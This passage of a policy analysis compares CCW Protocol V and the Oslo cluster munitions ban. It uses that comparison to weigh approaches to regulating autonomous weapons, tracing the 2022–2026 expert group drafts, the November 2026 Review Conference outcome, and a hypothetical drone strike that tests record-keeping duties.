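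The evidence that deadlines help is weaker. The Oslo Process set a deadline and met it, while the talks on autonomous weapons had none. But the CCW negotiated Protocol V by consensus in under a year, less time than the Oslo Process took to produce its ban. Negotiators could work quickly in 2003 because their mandate had already removed the hardest questions, which suggests that agreement on the aim matters more than a deadline.

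Human Rights Watch and the clinic also credit the inclusivity of the Oslo Process. Survivors and NGOs spoke throughout, and Norway paid for delegates from poorer countries to attend. NGOs had almost the same standing as governments, although they could not formally propose treaty language. At the CCW in July 2022, by contrast, Russia and India tried to stop an NGO from commenting on a draft report. Inclusivity conflicts somewhat with common purpose, however, because a process that admits only states committed to a ban as full participants leaves out the governments most likely to use the weapon.

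All three processes produced a treaty. To know how much the four features contributed, we would also need to look at failed attempts outside the usual forums that had the same features. The comparison also leaves out differences in the weapons and in how much evidence of harm governments had seen. By 2006 diplomats could point to harm from cluster munitions in Kosovo, Iraq and Lebanon.

### What the absent powers mean for the argument

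One reply is that a treaty on autonomous weapons needs to include the countries that are building them. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of the cluster munitions ban, but all three belong to Protocol V. Some defenders of the CCW would overstate the protocol's support by saying that all five permanent members of the Security Council backed it. Its adoption by consensus in 2003 meant only that none of the five objected, and the United States still preferred a non-binding document. When the protocol took effect in November 2006, France was the only one of the five that had joined, according to the list in UN Geneva's *CCW Third Review Conference adopts final declaration and agrees* (2006).

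All five have since joined Protocol V, but France and Britain are also parties to the ban. In 2006 Britain helped the United States block talks on cluster munitions, yet it joined the ban in 2010, fourteen years before it accepted the milder protocol. Its case shows that a government's position at the start of a negotiation can change.

Human Rights Watch and the clinic responded to the problem of absent powers by pointing out that more than half of the countries with stockpiles of cluster munitions, and two-thirds of producers and users, took part in the Oslo Process. They also argued that a strong treaty stigmatises a weapon even among states that do not join, and wrote that many of the 47 countries with stocks outside the ban were phasing theirs out. That was a reasonable argument in 2022. It is harder to make after the new production, transfers and use of 2025 and 2026, though nobody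 can say how much more use there would have been without the ban.

The ban has most clearly affected its own members. These may have been the states most willing to give up cluster munitions, and some might have scrapped their stocks anyway, but the French case suggests that the treaty made some difference. France had a fairly modern artillery shell, the Ogre, that scattered 63 submunitions, each with a self-destruct mechanism of the kind Switzerland had proposed in 2000. Borrie notes that France withdrew the Ogre from service in connection with signing the ban. Protocol V would not have required France to give it up.

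More great powers have joined Protocol V than the cluster munitions ban, but their membership counts for less because there is little evidence so far that it has changed what they do. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons therefore face a choice between weak rules that the main military powers might accept and strong rules that would at first bind mostly other countries. The experience with cluster munitions favours strong rules if the aim is to get many states to give up a weapon, but it suggests that such rules are much less likely to restrain a state that is already fighting a war and thinks it needs the weapon.

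### Did Protocol V delay the ban?

Protocol V could have delayed the ban by letting governments claim they had dealt with the problem. It also gave the CCW a success, which may have made its members more patient with the talks that followed. Three years passed between the protocol's adoption and Norway's announcement. After the CCW adopted a weak landmine protocol in May 1996, 75 governments that supported a ban met in Ottawa only five months later to plan one.

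There was far less support for a cluster munitions ban in 2003 than there had been for a mine ban in 1996. Even the new Cluster Munition Coalition called only for a moratorium on use. Joining Protocol V did not make governments lose interest in cluster munitions either. Of the 25 states behind the 2006 declaration on cluster munitions, 15 were already among the protocol's first 27 parties. The 15 included Norway, Ireland and the Holy See, which all later helped lead the Oslo Process.

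There is somewhat better evidence that the protocol helped prepare the ban. The Monitor's *Banning Cluster Munitions* says the protocol reinforced the principle that states bear responsibility for the harm their weapons cause after a conflict, but was insufficient for cluster munitions. The ban's own preamble welcomes the protocol. The Protocol V negotiations also gave NGOs and sympathetic diplomats several years of practice working together on the subject. But the same people would probably have met anyway, and the war in Lebanon would have happened without the protocol.

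Protocol V entered into force on 12 November 2006, in the middle of the Third Review Conference and five days before Norway's announcement. States therefore turned to a ban before anyone could know how well the protocol would work. Supporters and critics of the protocol could see only that its text did not restrict cluster munitions.

Protocol V probably did little either to delay the ban or to bring it about. Government files from 2004 to 2006 would be the best test. The case that it delayed the ban would be much stronger if officials who wanted to avoid negotiations on cluster munitions repeatedly cited the protocol as a reason, and wavering governments accepted that reason. The view that it helped bring about the ban would gain support if the Norwegian files showed that officials had used the protocol's clearance rules as a starting point for their own treaty.

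## Can Protocol V serve as a model for rules on autonomous weapons?

Protocol V is a useful model for getting armies to record what their weapons did and share that information, but a poor one for preventing wrongful attacks. Its preventive measures are voluntary, and its main remedy, clearance, works only on munitions still on the ground. In November 2026 CCW members agreed to spend two more years drafting an instrument on autonomous weapons, but did not decide whether it will be binding.

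### Which protocol is the example?

CCW members held informal meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts on the subject. The group's mandate for 2024 to 2026, reproduced in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, required it to take into account "the example of existing Protocols within the Convention". The 2022 mandate had almost the same wording. Neither mandate named a protocol, and the Convention's five protocols have little in common. Advocates of new rules tend to cite Protocol IV, which banned blinding lasers in 1995 before armies had used them.

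Natalie Nunn, a lawyer who specialises in the law of armed conflict, refers explicitly to Protocol V in the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026). Nunn would prefer a ban on weapons that select and attack people without meaningful human control, with strict rules for other autonomous functions. But Nunn argues that where states cannot yet agree on a ban, they can still agree on duties that limit harm. Armies would record what they used, where and under what settings, and share the information. They would make it possible to investigate harm to civilians, and provide help and remedies when autonomous functions cause unlawful harm. Designers would build in fail-safes and audit logs (stored records of what a system did) so investigators could trace responsibility.

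The recording and sharing duties closely resemble Article 4 of Protocol V, and help for victims has a weaker counterpart in Article 8. But the protocol contains no duty to investigate civilian harm, and its advice on design is voluntary and concerns reliability. Nunn wants treaty requirements and warns that if negotiations drift into non-binding "best practices", "the battlefield will supply the default rules". By that standard, Protocol V's approach to prevention is a model to avoid. Nunn also says the protocol shows that such duties can reduce harm, but the evidence does not support so strong a claim, because parties have carried out Article 4 poorly.

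### The good-practice proposals of 2022

The options the expert group considered in 2020 included a treaty, a political declaration, no new measures, and a non-binding collection of existing law and good practices. Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States proposed their own collection in *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022). The paper does not mention Protocol V, which Britain and Japan had not joined at the time, but it has a lot in common with the protocol's Technical Annex.

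Both documents cover weapons from design to use. The annex recommends live-firing tests over a range of conditions, and the six states recommend rigorous tests in realistic operational environments. Both also recommend training, although the six states mainly want operators and commanders to understand the limits of a system's autonomy. Unlike the annex, the six states also recommend reviewing the legality of new weapons and reporting and investigating incidents that may involve violations.

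The six states also suggest mechanisms that make a munition destroy or deactivate itself. Switzerland had proposed this for submunitions in 2000, but the annex left it out. In an autonomous weapon, such a mechanism reduces the number of duds and also limits how long the weapon can search for targets.

Under the 2022 proposal, CCW members "intend to" follow these practices "as appropriate" and share their experience voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. The United States wanted the same kind of document on explosive remnants in 2003, before it agreed to a treaty. Protocol V's voluntary measures are at least part of a treaty with some binding duties and regular meetings.

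Britain separately proposed a manual of law and best practice for each stage of a weapon's life, in *Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) document* (2022). Its models were the Montreux Document on private military companies, the Tallinn Manual on cyber operations and the San Remo Manual on naval warfare, none of which is a treaty. The outline is mostly questions for states to answer, including "What is an acceptable fail rate?", which Protocol V leaves open for ordinary munitions. Where states could not agree, the manual might list their different methods. That would make it easier to finish, but an army could choose whichever method it already used.

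### From draft text to expert report

From 2024 the expert group worked on a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, had compiled from states' proposals. The table compares the December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), with the two earlier documents.

| | Protocol V (2003) | Six-state paper (2022) | Draft text (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Voluntary | Good practice | States "should" test, including with realistic simulations |
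| Self-destruct or deactivation | Not mentioned | Suggested as a way to limit a weapon's operation | States "should" ensure timely deactivation, a self-destruct or similar mechanism, or both |
| After use | Binding but qualified duties to record munitions and share the data | Good practice to report and investigate possible violations | States "must" have internal mechanisms to investigate and report possible violations |

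Like Protocol V, the draft was firmer about what armies do after using a weapon than about testing and design. But the draft left open what kind of instrument it would become, and its "must" had no legal force. The duty to investigate was also narrower than Article 4 in one respect, because the mechanisms were internal. An army could have investigated its own mistake without telling the government of the place it had struck.

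In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the group's March session, Stop Killer Robots asked for the life-cycle measures to become legal requirements. Reaching Critical Will reported that some participants in informal talks in January had complained that the draft lacked previously agreed wording on predictability, traceability and reliability.

By July the chair's draft included requirements on all three, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty but wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC pointed out that a civilian bus that has carried soldiers may have gone back to civilian use by the time a weapon strikes it.

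The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the report calls for a responsible human chain of command, limits on targets, duration and area, and measures against biased data and excessive trust in machines. It also calls for weapons that people can stop or disable where feasible. The December draft did not apply "where feasible", a phrase also used in Protocol V, to deactivation.

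The report does not include the ICRC's two additions. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria told a preparatory meeting a week later that a few delegations had demanded sweeping changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Austria still thought the text was a solid basis for negotiations. The group had left the decision on whether to negotiate to the Review Conference in November.

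### The Review Conference of November 2026

Most states wanted to start negotiating a treaty. In early September, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reported that more than 70 accepted the group's work as a basis for negotiations. On 29 October, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to urge CCW members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. By halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

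Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. They argued that states should settle the remaining questions while negotiating rather than in another round of discussion. A more widely supported proposal set a deadline of 2028.

The United States proposed a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next Review Conference in 2031. It argued that states could revise such a document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits and that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians. Russia took a similar view of the law. Its delegate had told the September meeting that existing humanitarian law was fully applicable and that each state should choose its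 own methods of human control.

The decisive talks took place in private. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the drafts in detail, though from a pro-treaty viewpoint. By Thursday evening, every operative part of the 2028 proposal was in square brackets. The draft now included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".

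On Friday afternoon a new text proposed negotiating a "framework protocol", though hardly anyone seemed to know what that meant. Supporters of a treaty then made one concession after another:

1. The "framework protocol" became simply a "protocol".
2. The protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol".
3. The presumption disappeared, which left "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
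4. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
5. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had gone.

Russia had reportedly objected to both phrases that were dropped in the last step. Its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiations. The conference accepted the final wording, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

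日本時事新聞, drawing on the final document, reports that the expert group is to set out how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states can implement it, and to consider whether the law needs further development. The group will meet for ten days a year and report in 2028, when it will recommend a legal form for the instrument, which could be a binding protocol. The conference also endorsed the September report, although it failed to adopt an agenda or rules of procedure.

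The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity but saw a strong signal in the number of states that had supported negotiations. Campaigners were harsher. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a group that works on risks from AI, called it an "empty agreement". Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people would have to go outside the CCW. That is too dismissive of the text, since the new mandate covers the instrument itself and not only its "elements", as the previous one did. But Russia and the United States can each still block a binding result in 2028.

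### How the decision compares with the 2002 mandate

The CCW's 2002 mandate on explosive remnants also left the legal status of its "instrument" open, but it authorised states to negotiate. The proposal Russia rejected at two in the morning was therefore close in form to the mandate it had accepted in 2002.

The main difference was that the 2002 mandate had already excluded binding restrictions on weapons, whereas the 2026 proposal expressly included them. States could still agree on a binding text in 2028, as they did in 2003, but probably only if it required little of the United States and Russia.

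Based on Nunn's argument, states could compromise by negotiating binding rules on recording and investigation first and leaving bans for later. Løvold mentions no such proposal, so nobody knows whether it would have succeeded. If Russia's delegation really had no authority to negotiate on anything, a narrower subject would not have helped in November. It might help over the next two years, since the new mandate includes measures for carrying out existing law. The September report shows that states can agree on some of these measures without settling their legal status.

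### One munition, two failures

Suppose State A and State B are both parties to Protocol V, and State A launches a small drone with a warhead into territory held by State B. The drone circles for up to an hour, compares its camera images with a stored profile of an armoured vehicle, and dives at the first match without an operator's approval.

In the first case, the drone dives at a tank, but its fuze fails and it ends up in a ditch with a live warhead. Protocol V applies just as it would to a shell, even though software chose the target. But autonomy could make A's record of the strike less precise. Unless the drone reported its position, A may know only the area it was searching.

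In the second case, the drone misidentifies a tractor as an armoured vehicle, the warhead explodes, and the driver dies. Article 4 still requires A to record, as far as practicable, that it used the munition. But the strike leaves no unexploded munition to clear, and the information that the Technical Annex recommends recording would not explain why the drone targeted the tractor. Other humanitarian law applies to the attack, but Protocol V adds almost nothing beyond the duty to record.

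A comparable recording duty for autonomous weapons would need to cover the software version, the target profile, the limits on time and area, the person who authorised the launch, and what the sensors detected before the drone dived. An investigator could then tell whether a commander had chosen a reckless search area or the software had misread the image. If the software was at fault, every other drone running it may have the same fault.

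Recording could therefore prevent some later mistakes. Suppose A launches 1,000 of these drones and 2 percent attack the wrong target, causing 20 wrongful strikes. If A reviews its records after the first 200 launches, it should find about four. If a correction then cuts the error rate to 0.5 percent, the other 800 launches will cause about four more, making eight in total instead of 20. But the review does not help the victims of those eight strikes, whereas a clearance team that reaches a dud in time can prevent all the harm the dud would have done.

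Protocol V can give the main duty to whoever controls the land partly because B can also clear A's duds without A's cooperation. But B cannot correct A's software, which A can copy to other weapons or sell. Nunn argues in a Lieber Institute article that people can map and clear a minefield, but that removing targeting software will be much harder once it has spread through armies and their suppliers. That difficulty is a good reason to make rules early, and also a reason not to rely on remedies like those in Protocol V.

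Sharing the records would be difficult too, because under Article 4 they would go to B, A's recent enemy. Target profiles and sensor data could show B how to deceive the next drone. Governments that consider fuze-disarming procedures too sensitive to share are unlikely to hand over this material. It might be better for A to tell B only which weapon struck, where and when, and to give the full log to an independent investigator who would keep it confidential, but Protocol V doesn't provide for such an investigator.

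Technical obstacles also limit record-keeping. Armies want autonomous weapons partly because jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator. Without that link, the drone cannot send back what its camera saw, and the explosion will probably destroy any copy on board. A qualifier like "as far as practicable" would then excuse gaps in the record just when the software was acting most independently.

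It may also be unclear what counts as the weapon. Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the September report's definition could cover a loose network of sensors and computers. The parts that find, confirm and attack a target might change from one strike to the next, so a recording rule would have to specify which parts must keep a log.

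Protocol V could combine binding rules on recording with voluntary advice on design because soldiers can record the use of a shell however it was built. Irish soldiers, for example, can meet Article 4's requirements by filling in a form after they fire. But nobody can recover the images from a drone's camera unless the manufacturer designed the drone to save or transmit them. A binding duty to record the use of autonomous weapons would therefore achieve little without a binding duty to build weapons that can keep the records.
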